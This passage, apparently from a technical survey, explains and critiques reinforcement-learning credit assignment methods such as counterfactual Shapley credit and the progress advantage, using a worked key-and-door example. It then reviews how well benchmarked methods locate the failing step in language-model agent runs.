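where Φₜ is information about the rest of the episode, and V(sₜ, Φₜ) is the average return from the state given that information. Φₜ must carry no information about the action, so P(aₜ | sₜ, Φₜ) has to equal π(aₜ | sₜ). If it does, the average policy update stays the same and the credits are no noisier than with the ordinary baseline. If it doesn't, the baseline absorbs the action's own effect, and good play looks like luck.

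In the key episode, Φ for the choice about the key can include the door, because the agent flips a coin for the door whether or not it has the key. The average return at door A is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, so taking the key gets a credit of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. For the wave, Φ can include the reward, because waving doesn't affect it. The baseline then equals the actual return, so waving gets exactly 0 in every episode. For the door, Φ has to stay empty, because the only later event is the reward, which depends on the door. Choosing door A gets 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, which includes 0.2 that came from luck.

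In practice, a network learns Φ, a summary of the whole episode that is trained to predict the return. A second network tries to predict the action from Φ, and the first network is penalised when Φ helps it do so. In a one-step test task with random noise added to the reward, ordinary policy gradient got much worse as the noise increased, while CCA's performance hardly changed. But CCA did worse when there was almost no noise. Φ still contained traces of the action, so CCA attributed to chance part of a reward that the action had fully determined.

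CCA's advantage was clearest on a task like COCOA's, with a key, ten apples and a door that gives a reward of 1 if the agent has the key. When each apple was worth either 1 or 10, depending on the episode, CCA learned much faster than a standard actor-critic, which needed about 3 billion steps to open the door 80% of the time. When every apple was worth 1, both methods solved the task.

CCA's link to counterfactuals is narrower than its name suggests, because its theorem concerns a counterfactual in which Φ is the only evidence. In the key example, Φ includes the fact that the agent opened door A but not that the door gave a reward. The difference between taking and leaving the key is then 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which is below the minimum probability of necessity of 0.75. CCA can avoid choosing a causal model because it ignores the reward.

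The same paper describes a variant that does use the reward. It learns a model with an explicit chance variable, infers which values of that variable fit the episode, and averages the baseline over them. For the key, the credit is 0.375 if a single draw decides what happens with and without the key, 0.4 if the draws are independent and 0.5 if they are opposed. Dividing these credits by 0.5, the probability that the agent would have left the key, gives the three probabilities of necessity: 0.75, 0.8 and 1. The variant can therefore measure necessity only if its model of chance is right, but the data fit all three models equally well.

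### Matching luck by percentile

Mesnard et al. (2023), in *Quantile Credit Assignment*, treat the percentile of a return as a measure of luck. If an action's return was at the 90th percentile of the returns it can produce, the method compares it with the 90th percentile for the other actions. Li and colleagues write the credit as

Q(s, a, τ) − Σₐ′ π(a′ | s) Q(s, a′, τ)

where τ is the percentile of the actual return and Q(s, a, τ) is the return at that percentile for action a.

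The key episode has only two possible returns, so a reward of 1 covers a range of percentiles, and we average the credit over that range. With the key, rewards occupy the top 40% of outcomes, and without it the top 20%. In the top 20%, the agent would also get a reward without the key, so the key's credit is 0. In the next 20%, it would get a reward only with the key, so the credit is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The key's average credit is therefore 0.25. Waving gets 0 and door A gets 0.5, so all three credits match those from return-conditional hindsight.

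Percentiles handle failures better than hindsight, which gives 0 to every step of a failed key episode. If door A gives no reward, all three steps still get 0, because that failure was bad luck. If the agent opens door B, the door step gets −0.4 on average and the other steps get 0. GAE couldn't distinguish these two failures.

But the comparison assumes that an outcome that is lucky for one action would be equally lucky for the others. This is true if a single draw decides both cases, but not if the draws are opposed. According to the paper's abstract, the method gives an unbiased policy gradient, lower variance and better results than earlier methods on very difficult credit tasks. This is evidence about training.

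### Replaying an episode with other actions

Li and colleagues object that these methods judge one action at a time and neglect the combined effect of the later ones. In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, they set four requirements for causal credit, all of them relative to a baseline policy that supplies the alternative actions:

- Causal admissibility: an action that didn't cause the outcome gets no credit.
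- Causal power: an action that did cause the outcome gets some credit.
- Causal normality: of two actions with equal effects, the one that the baseline policy was less likely to take gets more credit.
- Causal effect scaling: with the same baseline, an action with a larger effect gets more credit.

To measure effects, their method replays the recorded episode with some of the actions replaced:

1. Choose a set Z of steps to replace.
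2. At each step in Z, draw an action from the baseline policy.
3. At every other step, repeat the recorded action if the replay is in the recorded state. If it isn't, let the agent's policy choose.
4. If the state and action both match the record, reuse the recorded reward and next state. Otherwise, simulate new ones.

The value f(Z) is the recorded return minus the return of the replay. The credit for step t is its Shapley value, a way of dividing a joint result among the members of a team that Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953:

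φₜ = Σ_Z [|Z|! (T − |Z| − 1)! / T!] × [f(Z with t) − f(Z)]

The sum covers every set Z that doesn't contain t, and T is the number of steps. It gives the same result as replacing the steps one after another, recording how much the return falls at each replacement, and averaging over all possible orders.

Suppose the baseline in the key episode is a coin flip at every step, and the state at the door records only the key. Here are the average results:

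| Steps replaced | Average return of the replay | f |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the key | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Opening door A | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.35 | 0.65 |

If we replace the key choice first, the key accounts for 0.4 and the door for 0.25. If we replace the door first, the door accounts for 0.5 and the key for 0.15. The averages are 0.275 for the key and 0.375 for the door. Waving gets 0, because replacing it never changes the return. The credits add up to 0.65, the difference between the recorded return and the return when all the steps are replaced.

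The averaging removes an unfairness in RUDDER's shares. For the three-digit lock, RUDDER gives the last digit a hundred times the share of the first, while Shapley credit gives each digit 0.333.

### Estimating the credits

An episode of 100 steps has 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets, so the method samples a few of them. Each replay contributes to the credit of every step:

estimate for step t = average over replays of f(Z) × κₜ(Z)/Q(Z)

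Here Q(Z) is the probability of sampling the set. The weight κₜ(Z) is positive if the replay replaced step t and negative if it didn't. Li and colleagues sample very small and very large sets most often, because those have the largest weights. They can also use a critic's forecast in place of the end of a replay, which reduces noise but adds the critic's errors.

A useless action gets zero credit only when the value is exact or averaged over many replays. If the key episode is replayed once with the wave and the door choice replaced, and the agent opens door B, the basic estimate is about 1.2 for the wave, 1.2 for the door and −2.5 for the key. Li and colleagues used one replay per episode in several training experiments, where such errors can average out. To explain an episode in the DoorKey task, they used 4,096 replays.

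### How well the credits worked

The main experiment separates skill from luck. The agent makes 100 choices between two actions, and the first choice sends it down one of two branches. On the skill branch, the last action decides whether it gets a reward of 1 or 0. On the luck branch, it gets a reward half the time at the second step, whatever it does, and the last action has no effect. Li and colleagues trained agents with PPO on the Shapley credits, replaying past episodes with large credits more often, and compared them with ordinary PPO, REINFORCE (the simplest policy gradient) and eight earlier credit methods. They ran each condition 50 times.

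Without noise, several older methods did as well as or better than the new one. With random noise of standard deviation 3 added to every reward, the new method did best and all the others got worse. Wherever the replay matches the record, it reuses the recorded noise, which then cancels when the method subtracts one return from the other.

The second experiment was a combination lock with 5 to 25 steps. Correct actions move the agent forward without a reward until it completes the chain, which gives 1. A shortcut at any step ends the episode with about half that reward. Every run started with one successful episode in memory, so the experiment tested whether a method could learn from a known success. Only the new method still worked beyond 10 steps, and every rival had collapsed by 15. The new method failed without its replay scheme, and PPO still failed when given only that scheme. The new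 method also got worse on long locks, because random replacements almost always break the chain and leave a return of 0. It needed fewer episodes than its rivals but not less simulation, because it ran 16 replays per episode.

The DoorKey experiment uses credit to explain how an agent in a small grid world picks up a key, unlocks a door and reaches a goal in 13 steps. When the baseline was random actions, the credit was nearly even across the steps, tapering off after the agent unlocked the door. Li and colleagues then used a baseline that heads straight for the goal and ignores walls. The steps after the door got almost no credit, because the baseline would have taken them too. The credit was split equally among picking up the key, unlocking the door and the moves in the first room that the baseline couldn't reproduce.

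### Which methods credit a useless last action?

Li and colleagues also compared the credits directly on a version of the skill-and-luck task in which the agent chooses at random. On the luck branch, only the advantage and Shapley credit gave the last action a credit of 0.

A broader comparison uses another task, in which only the first of 100 actions matters and every reward has noise with a standard deviation of 10. These are the ratings for methods that earlier sections describe, and for the three introduced here:

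| Method | No credit for non-causes | Credit for every cause |
|---|---|---|
| TD learning | No | Partly |
| RUDDER | No | Partly |
| Direct advantage estimation | Partly | No |
| Hindsight credit assignment | Partly | No |
| Hindsight-DICE | Partly | No |
| CCA | Partly | Partly |
| COCOA | Yes | No |
| Quantile credit, exact | Yes | Yes |
| Quantile credit, learned | Yes | No |
| Counterfactual Shapley | Yes | Yes |

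Some of the ratings reflect how well a method learned under heavy noise rather than what its formula measures. Quantile credit, for example, meets both requirements when computed exactly but only one when learned. Shapley credit also has an advantage over the other methods because it relies on a simulator that can continue from any state.

On the skill-and-luck task, Li and colleagues also report that only their method gives the first action more credit in a skill episode than in a luck episode. If we apply the replay rules to a coin-flipping agent, the first action gets 0.125 after a skilful win and an average of 0 on the luck branch. That average combines 0.25 when the luck branch gives a reward and −0.25 when it doesn't, so the first action gets twice as much credit in a single lucky win as in a single skilful one.

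### Testing the causal claim

A Shapley credit depends on the baseline policy, as Li and colleagues say themselves. These are the credits for the fully trained agent, which always takes the key, waves and opens door A:

| Baseline policy | Taking the key | Waving | Opening door A |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own policy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin flips | 0.275 | 0 | 0.375 |
| The opposite action at every step | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 |
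| The same actions, but without taking the key | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

The first row uses the baseline that Li and colleagues use throughout training, and it shows the same vanishing credit as the advantages. The last row is the but-for test for the key, and 0.8 is the key's probability of necessity if the draws are independent. A baseline that differs only at the door would give the door a credit of 1. The replays can therefore measure necessity one step at a time. The Shapley averaging lowers the numbers because it has to make the credits add up.

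The 0.8 assumes that chance events in different situations are independent. That assumption doesn't change the best policy, because training depends only on averages, but an explanation of one episode depends on which causal model is true. With the opposite action as the baseline, the credit for the key is 0.3 if the draws are independent. Assuming both doors behave alike without the key, the credit would be 0.25 if a single draw decided the outcome with and without the key, and 0.5 if the draws were opposed.

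The assumption can even give credit to an action that does nothing. Suppose the state at the door records whether the agent waved. A replay without the wave then reaches a different state, so the coin-flipping agent chooses a door again and the simulator redraws the reward. With coin flips as the baseline, waving gets a credit of 0.14. Li and colleagues can still say that the admissibility requirement holds, because in their causal model waving changes which random draws the agent gets. But few people would conclude from this that waving helped.

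Their skill-and-luck task couldn't reveal this problem, because the actions in the middle don't change the state and the luck branch gives its reward before the last action. If the reward came at the last step instead, a replay with a different last action would have to redraw it. After a lucky win, the useless last action would then get 0.19 credit.

Shapley credits can also fail the causal power requirement. Suppose a lamp lights when exactly one of two switches is up. The agent always puts the first up and the second down, and the baseline policy always does the reverse. Replacing only one of the agent's actions with the baseline's turns the lamp off, but replacing both leaves it on. Each action therefore gets +1 if we replace it first and −1 if we replace it second, for an average of 0, even though the lamp would have been off without it. The proof that Shapley credits satisfy causal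 power overlooks that positive and negative terms can cancel.

Li and colleagues list the independence assumption and the need for a simulator as limitations, and leave tests on Atari games and simulated robots to future work.

### Turning explanations into rewards

Corcoll and colleagues work in the opposite direction, from explanations to credit. Their Explanatory World Models give a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the record of an episode. The language model lists the earlier events that help explain an outcome and gives each a weight between 0 and 1. A program then divides the reward among those events in proportion to their weights, and can repeat the process to explain the events themselves.

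In one episode of Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, the agent earned 4 points for collecting wood, making a wooden sword and collecting stone. The first round of explanations moved the points to these three achievements. The second round moved some of the points to placing a table and making a pickaxe, which had made the later achievements possible.

The program loses information when it turns the weights into shares. Even if the language model gave the key and the door their exact probabilities of necessity, say 0.75 and 1, the shares would be 0.43 and 0.57.

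Corcoll and colleagues wrote six versions of the prompt, based on different ideas of what makes a good explanation. The one based on Halpern's account of causation tells the language model to consider whether removing or weakening an event would make the outcome less expected. This resembles a but-for test, but it relies on the language model's judgement instead of a causal model. They compared the six versions only on video recommendation, by measuring how well a small language model trained on the resulting credits predicted users' engagement. The largest gain in telling liked videos from skipped ones came from a version that looks for broad patterns in a user's preferences, not from the Halpern version.

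In the Crafter experiments, the agent got all its rewards for technology achievements at the end of the episode. PPO stayed close to random play. LaRe, an earlier credit method based on language models, did better, and Explanatory World Models did better still. Their scores were close when episodes were capped at 150 steps, but with a cap of 1,000 steps, Explanatory World Models scored about twice as much as LaRe.

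In WordCraft, the agent combines items according to recipes to make a target item. When the target required two combinations, all the methods reached the maximum return. When it required three, PPO did little better than random and LaRe barely learned, while the new method came close to a version that used the true recipes as its explanations.

This is the closest the game experiments come to checking the explanations against true causes, but it compares the agents' returns. Corcoll and colleagues don't report how often the language model named the right combinations, although the known recipes would make this easy to measure. The nearly equal returns show only that the explanations were good enough for training.

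Another of their experiments shows that a wrong explanation can also improve performance. In a simulated video service, users left when recommendations repeated the same tags too often. The language model's explanation became a rule that blocked any video sharing a tag with the last five recommendations, although the simulator's look-back setting was 10. The rule still raised the average return from 3.8 to 6.7, while a filter based on the true rule reached 15.7.

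The method also relies on the language model's prior knowledge. In a film recommendation test, it did worse when Corcoll and colleagues hid the film names. On video data with anonymous identifiers, it did worse than ordinary training on the reward for each recommendation. A language model that has learned what keys are for might therefore credit the key even in an environment where door A works just as well without it.

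## Can credit signals find the failing step of a language-model agent?

A language-model agent works through a task by writing text, calling tools such as a web browser, and reading the results. When a long run fails, its developers want to know which step to fix. Most of the models behind these agents have been trained with reinforcement learning, so a credit signal left over from training would let developers find that step with little extra work.

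### What credit these models get in training

Language models act one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and one step of an agent, such as a message or a tool call, may contain hundreds of them. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, has no critic to tell the tokens apart. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each answer with the rest:

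credit = (return − average return of the group) / standard deviation of the group's returns

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same credit. Suppose a group contains ten key episodes, three of which earn the reward of 1. The average return is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.46, so in a rewarded episode, taking the key, waving and opening door A each get (1 − 0.3)/0.46 = 1.53. The chess program that credited every move with the result of the game did much the same. You therefore can't tell from a full log of GRPO's credits which step of a run mattered. PPO gives each token its own advantage, but it needs a critic to do so, and developers usually release a model without its critic.

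Process reward models are a more promising source, because they score every step of an answer. Some learn from human labels that mark steps as correct or incorrect. Others learn from rollouts, in which a program restarts the model several times from each step and records how often it succeeds. The success rate estimates the value of the situation after the step. In the key episode, the values would be 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8, the same forecasts that RUDDER uses. But with eight rollouts per step, an estimate of 0.4 has a standard error of 0.17, which is larger than the advantage of taking the key.

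Researchers have built process reward models mostly for mathematics, where restarting takes only computing time. In *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), Oh, Li and colleagues point out that an agent may send an email or delete a file, which makes repeated restarts impractical. Models trained on mathematics also transfer poorly to agent tasks. When Oh and colleagues used one such model, ThinkPRM-7B, to choose the best of eight runs on four agent benchmarks, its choices succeeded less often than the average run, at 30.9% against 33.1% for one agent and 52.2% against 54.7% for another.

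### Comparing the trained model with an earlier version

GRPO's credits are uninformative in a single run, but their sum over the whole of training is not. As with the chess program, the errors tend to cancel over many runs, so the finished model's probabilities contain information that no single credit does. Oh and colleagues extract it by comparing the trained model with a reference, a version of the same model from before reinforcement learning. They call the result the progress advantage:

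progress advantage = β log [π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)]

Here π* is the trained policy and π_ref is the reference policy. A token's score is positive if training made the token more likely and negative if less likely. The constant β doesn't change the order of the scores, so Oh and colleagues leave it out.

They prove that this ratio is exactly an advantage if training has found the policy that maximises

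E[Σ (r(s, a) − β log [π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)])]

The second term is a penalty for moving away from the reference. Its average is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The proof goes as follows:

1. Define values that include the penalty. Q(s, a) is the reward plus the expected value of the next state, and V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) [Q(s, a) − β log (π(a | s)/π_ref(a | s))].
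2. Find the probabilities that maximise V(s) and add up to 1. They are π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) exp(Q*(s, a)/β) / Z(s), where Z(s) = Σₐ π_ref(a | s) exp(Q*(s, a)/β).
3. Take logarithms, which gives β log (π*/π_ref) = Q*(s, a) − β log Z(s).
4. Substitute this into the formula for V(s). The action values cancel and leave V*(s) = β log Z(s), so the log ratio times β is Q*(s, a) − V*(s).

Earlier work used the same ratio to recover the reward itself, but that works only if the text so far fully determines the next state. Tool outputs and users' replies violate this condition. The advantage formula still holds, because Q* already averages over everything the tools and users might return.

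We can work this out for the key episode if the coin-flipping agent is the reference and β is 0.5:

| Step | Reference probability | Trained probability | Progress advantage | Ordinary advantage of the trained policy | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the key | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.75 to 1 |
| Waving | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Opening door A | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 1 |

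Waving gets a score of 0 because neither choice is better, so the penalty keeps the policy at even odds. The scores also persist through further training, unlike advantages relative to the agent's own policy. If the penalty is very small, the trained agent takes the key and opens door A almost every time, and the log ratio for each action approaches log 2 = 0.69.

To assign blame to a step, we have to combine the scores of its tokens. Nothing outside the model happens between the tokens of a step, so the value after each token is the value before the next. When we add up the token scores, these intermediate values cancel, leaving the advantage of the whole step. Oh and colleagues also tried other rules, such as taking the average, lowest or highest token score, and used whichever worked best for each task.

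These rules can identify different steps as the worst. Suppose a 300-token message scores −0.01 per token and a five-token tool call scores −0.5 per token. The message looks worse by sum (−3 versus −2.5), but the tool call looks far worse by average. The theorem supports only the sum, which tends to give long steps extreme scores when small errors in the ratios are in the same direction.

### How well the progress advantage worked

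Failure attribution means naming the step responsible for a failed run. Oh and colleagues tested it on Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs by groups of agents that used GPT-4o. The tasks involve browsing the web, reading files and writing code. An algorithm designed the agent groups in 126 of the runs, which average 9 steps. People designed the system behind the other 58, which average 29 steps. Each run has a label for its decisive step.

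The test picks the lowest-scoring step and counts it as correct if it matches the label. Oh and colleagues chart the accuracies and call them promising on both sets. They say the method rivals AgenTracer on the hand-crafted set. AgenTracer is an 8-billion-parameter model that its developers trained for this task on about 2,500 failed runs with labelled steps.

Oh and colleagues' detailed figures are for whole runs. Using the progress advantage to choose among eight runs raised the success rate from 33.1% for an average run to 38.8% with Gemma4-4B, and from 54.7% to 62.1% with Qwen3.5-9B. They also measured how often a successful run scores higher than a failed one, where 0.5 is chance. The progress advantage reached 0.78 on airline customer-service tasks, against 0.64 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge, and 0.67 on retail tasks, against 0.82 for Claude. The airline set has only 50 tasks, and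 Oh and colleagues don't claim a statistically significant improvement.

A score can rank whole runs well without locating the error. In the retail tasks, successful and failed runs had similar average scores until the very end, which is too late to help locate an early mistake. In the airline tasks, the averages differed from the start, which might partly reflect how hard each task was for the agent.

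Two puzzle games provided a more controlled check, because Oh and colleagues trained the agent themselves and knew the true reference. They sampled 128 runs from each of 64 starting positions and let the score choose one:

- In Sokoban, where every move has a certain result, the true reference led to a successful run every time. Using the base model in its place, as outsiders usually have to, improved on a random choice by only 4.1 points. Blending the weights of the base and final models recovered about 60% of the difference.
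- In FrozenLake, a move goes where the agent intended only 80% of the time. All three references gave similar gains and fell far short of the best possible choice.

An advantage can't show whether a good move slipped, so we should expect the FrozenLake result. The experiments in the two games did not test whether the lowest-scoring step in a failed run caused the failure.

### Where the score can mislead

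The theorem assumes that training reached the optimum, and Oh and colleagues concede that outsiders can hardly check this. Suppose GRPO training left the agent always waving because waving happened to accompany many of its early successes. The log ratio for waving would then be log 2, the same as for the key and the door, although the optimal policy would still wave half the time. Someone with only the two models couldn't tell this accidental change from the useful ones.

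The advantage also depends on the reward developers used in training. If a model learned to please users or solve mathematics problems, the ratio measures progress towards those goals. In a multi-agent web search, a polite message could therefore score well for reasons unrelated to the answer.

Many developers clip the ratio between the new and old probabilities instead of using a KL penalty. Oh and colleagues prove that if every ratio to the reference stays between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, the KL divergence is at most about ε²/2. The trained model then stays close to the reference, but its log ratios need not equal advantages, because that result came from the penalty. In practice, clipping usually limits each update relative to the model just before it, so many small updates can still take the model far from where it started.

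Comparing scores between steps creates another problem. Ordinary advantages average 0 under the agent's policy, but progress advantages don't, because V* subtracts the penalty from the average action value. The score is therefore

progress advantage = [Q*(s, a) − average of Q* under π*] + β × KL divergence at s

At the doors in the key episode, the extra term is 0.12, almost half of door A's score of 0.25. The term is large where training changed the model a lot and 0 where it changed nothing. A rule that picks the lowest score therefore tends to pick steps that training hardly affected. Some step always has the lowest score, so in the failed version of the key episode the rule would pick the wave as the failing step, as it would with ordinary advantages.

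Choosing the best combination rule for each task makes the results look better than a new user could expect. Oh and colleagues repeated two of their applications with one fixed rule for each. For choosing among runs, the method's average rank worsened from 1.50 to 2.44, still the best of the eight methods. For predicting success, it worsened from 1.62 to 3.75, behind the Claude judge. They chose these fixed rules using results from the same data, and they report no fixed-rule test for failure attribution.

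Who&When also requires scoring another model's decisions, because GPT-4o produced the runs and smaller open models score them. This can work to some extent. When Gemma4-4B scored airline runs by two other models, it ranked successes above failures about 75% and 73% of the time. But the scoring models receive only the last 16,384 tokens of a log, which excludes the early steps of very long runs, where a failure may have begun.

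### Methods that read the log instead

Most work on failure attribution analyses the log directly and does not use training credit. The main difficulty is that the consequences of an error often look worse than the error itself. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Who&When in which a wrong click at step 12 takes the browser to an irrelevant page and the agents spend the later steps on failed attempts to recover. A method that scores each step separately may pick one of those attempts instead of the click.

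An exact advantage would not have this problem, because it gives a sensible recovery attempt a good score however bad the situation is. This is the best theoretical reason to want a credit signal here. Methods without one have to work out which steps depend on which.

*FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) first has a language model describe how the task should go, given the task, the agents' roles, their tools and the wrong answer. The model doesn't yet see the intermediate steps, so the agents' mistaken reasoning can't influence the description. FALAT then looks for steps that depart from this description and labels the links between them, for example to mark that a step merely builds on an earlier one or corrects an earlier error. It keeps the best three of the remaining candidates and assesses from the evidence in the log whether fixing each would have led to the right answer.

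*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) builds a graph of which steps use which earlier results, then traces how each suspected error spread. In one example, the agents must count the films shared by two top-ten lists. Step 12 retrieves a ranking that includes *Demon Slayer*, step 16 leaves the film out of the comparison, and step 19 reports five films instead of six. DeFA picks step 16, as the annotators did. When Deng and colleagues removed the links showing how errors spread but kept the same candidate steps, accuracy fell from 52.7% to 40.2%.

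Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues avoid asking a language model for a verdict. Their method, SOAP, records a model's internal activations as it reads each step of many failed runs, and finds the patterns that ordinary steps share. A step that fits a selected band of these patterns poorly gets a high error score S. SOAP then uses attention, the weights that show how much the model draws on earlier text, to pass part of each later step's score back:

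final score of step i = S(i) + γ × (attention-weighted average of S over later steps)

This resembles an eligibility trace based on the model's attention instead of elapsed time. The method finds the patterns without step labels, but Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues use labels from a fifth of the runs to choose settings such as γ and the band of patterns.

Other researchers use the labels to train a small model on activations. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with 1,496 failed and 1,044 successful runs. It reports beating the strongest earlier method by 5.65 percentage points on the algorithm-generated set (about seven runs) and 9.19 points on the hand-crafted set (about five runs). *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations.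 On the algorithm-generated runs, a probe on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 found the labelled step 47.6% of the time, while the model named it at most 14.3% of the time when asked. The paper concludes that models encode the answer but fail to state it. But the probe was trained on labelled steps from the same benchmark, so it could also have learned what annotators tend to label.

Zheng and colleagues also asked much stronger models directly which step failed, and the results are hard to beat. The table's last column is an average of the two sets weighted by size, because Deng and colleagues report only a combined figure. CHIEF and ErrorProbe are earlier methods that use language models to trace a failure back through the log.

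| Method | Model | Algorithm-generated (%) | Hand-crafted (%) | Both (%) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | GPT-4o | 14.8 | 6.9 | 12.3 | Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues |
| CHIEF | MiniMax 2.5; DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.3 | 17.0 | 30.9 | Rafi and colleagues |
| ErrorProbe | Qwen3.5-9B | 39.7 | 21.8 | 34.1 | Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues |
| FALAT | Best for each set | 46.0 | 29.1 | 40.7 | Rafi and colleagues |
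| Linear probe | Qwen 2.5 7B | 47.6 | 28.6 | 41.6 | Zheng and colleagues |
| SOAP | Qwen3.5-9B | 47.6 | 34.5 | 43.5 | Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues |
| Direct question | Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0 | 39.3 | 43.9 | Zheng and colleagues |
| Direct question | GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4 | 35.7 | 47.1 | Zheng and colleagues |
| DeFA | GLM-5.2 | – | – | 52.7 | Deng and colleagues |

A random guess would be right at least 11% of the time on the algorithm-generated runs and 3% on the hand-crafted ones, so all the recent methods do better than chance. Their ranking is much less certain. SOAP's scores come from half of the runs, and Zheng and colleagues' percentages are consistent with test sets of 63 and 28 runs. With 28 runs, a score of 35% has a standard error of 9 percentage points, and Opus 4.8 beats GPT-5.6 Terra on the hand-crafted set by a single run.

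The choice of model also matters as much as the method. CHIEF scores 37.3% on the algorithm-generated runs in Rafi and colleagues' comparison. In Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues' comparison, it scores 25.9% with GPT-4o and 17.5% with an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Outperforming a direct question to GPT-4o is therefore weak evidence for a method when a newer model can do as well when asked directly.

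Long runs, where developers most need help, remain difficult for all methods. DeFA with GLM-5.2 finds the labelled step in 45.8% of runs with 11 to 32 steps, but only 17.2% of runs with 33 to 130 steps.

### What the labels measure

These accuracies measure agreement with a label, so what they show about causes depends on what the label means. The decisive step is usually defined as the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed. Jin and colleagues define a procedure that keeps everything before a step, replaces the step's action with a feasible correct one, and lets the agents continue from there. The step is decisive if the agents then succeed, and the target is the earliest decisive step.

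This is a but-for test, but unlike the one we applied to the key episode, it lets the later steps change. A single lucky rerun could therefore make even the wave look decisive.

The definition also depends on what counts as a correction. If any replacement were allowed, step 1 would be decisive in almost any run, because someone could replace the first message with the right answer. The words "error" and "feasible" rule this out, but applying them requires judging what the agent should have known at the time. In the film example, step 16 is easy to identify as an error because the table the agent was reading contained the missing film. The judgement is much harder when an agent chose a reasonable search query that happened to return a misleading page.

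Some failures have no single decisive step. If an agent misreads the question and later makes an arithmetic mistake, correcting only one of these still gives a wrong answer. For such cases, Rafi and colleagues define a decisive set, the smallest group of steps that would have to be corrected to get the expected answer. Who&When labels only one step per run, so a method that finds both mistakes scores no higher on it.

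People chose the labels by studying the runs. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues call such annotations costly and often ambiguous, since they may require expert knowledge of the task. Disagreement between annotators would limit the accuracy we can expect from any method. If two careful readers pick the same step in only 70% of runs, a method as good as either reader would score about 70%, and a higher score might mean it had learned one annotator's habits.

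Near misses suggest that the rankings depend heavily on whether a method must find the exact step. In Deng and colleagues' tests with GLM-5.2, a single question about the whole log found the labelled step in 17.9% of runs and came within one step of it in 46.7%. For DeFA the figures were 52.7% and 57.1%. The single-question method was therefore off by exactly one step in 29% of runs, perhaps because it confused an error with its immediate consequence or miscounted the steps. A developer reading the log around the suggested step would lose little from such a miss, but the two methods score very differently on exact accuracy.

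Who&When Pro provides a cleaner test because it inserts errors into runs under controlled conditions. On 300 of its text runs, DeFA with GLM-5.2 found the error 80.3% of the time, compared with 69.7% for the single-question method. Much of the difficulty of the original benchmark may therefore come from its labels, although artificial errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones. Who&When Pro also sometimes accepts several answers for the same run, which raises the scores.

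Some researchers do intervene on the runs. AgenTracer created training labels by replaying runs with corrected steps and by inserting faults. Deng and colleagues also describe two systems, REFLECT and CausalFlow, that assess responsibility by changing steps or replaying a run with a repair. Checking a Who&When label this way would require many reruns from the labelled step with the correction and equally many without it, the same control as in the fidelity tests. Even then, agents that search the live web might find different pages than in the original run.
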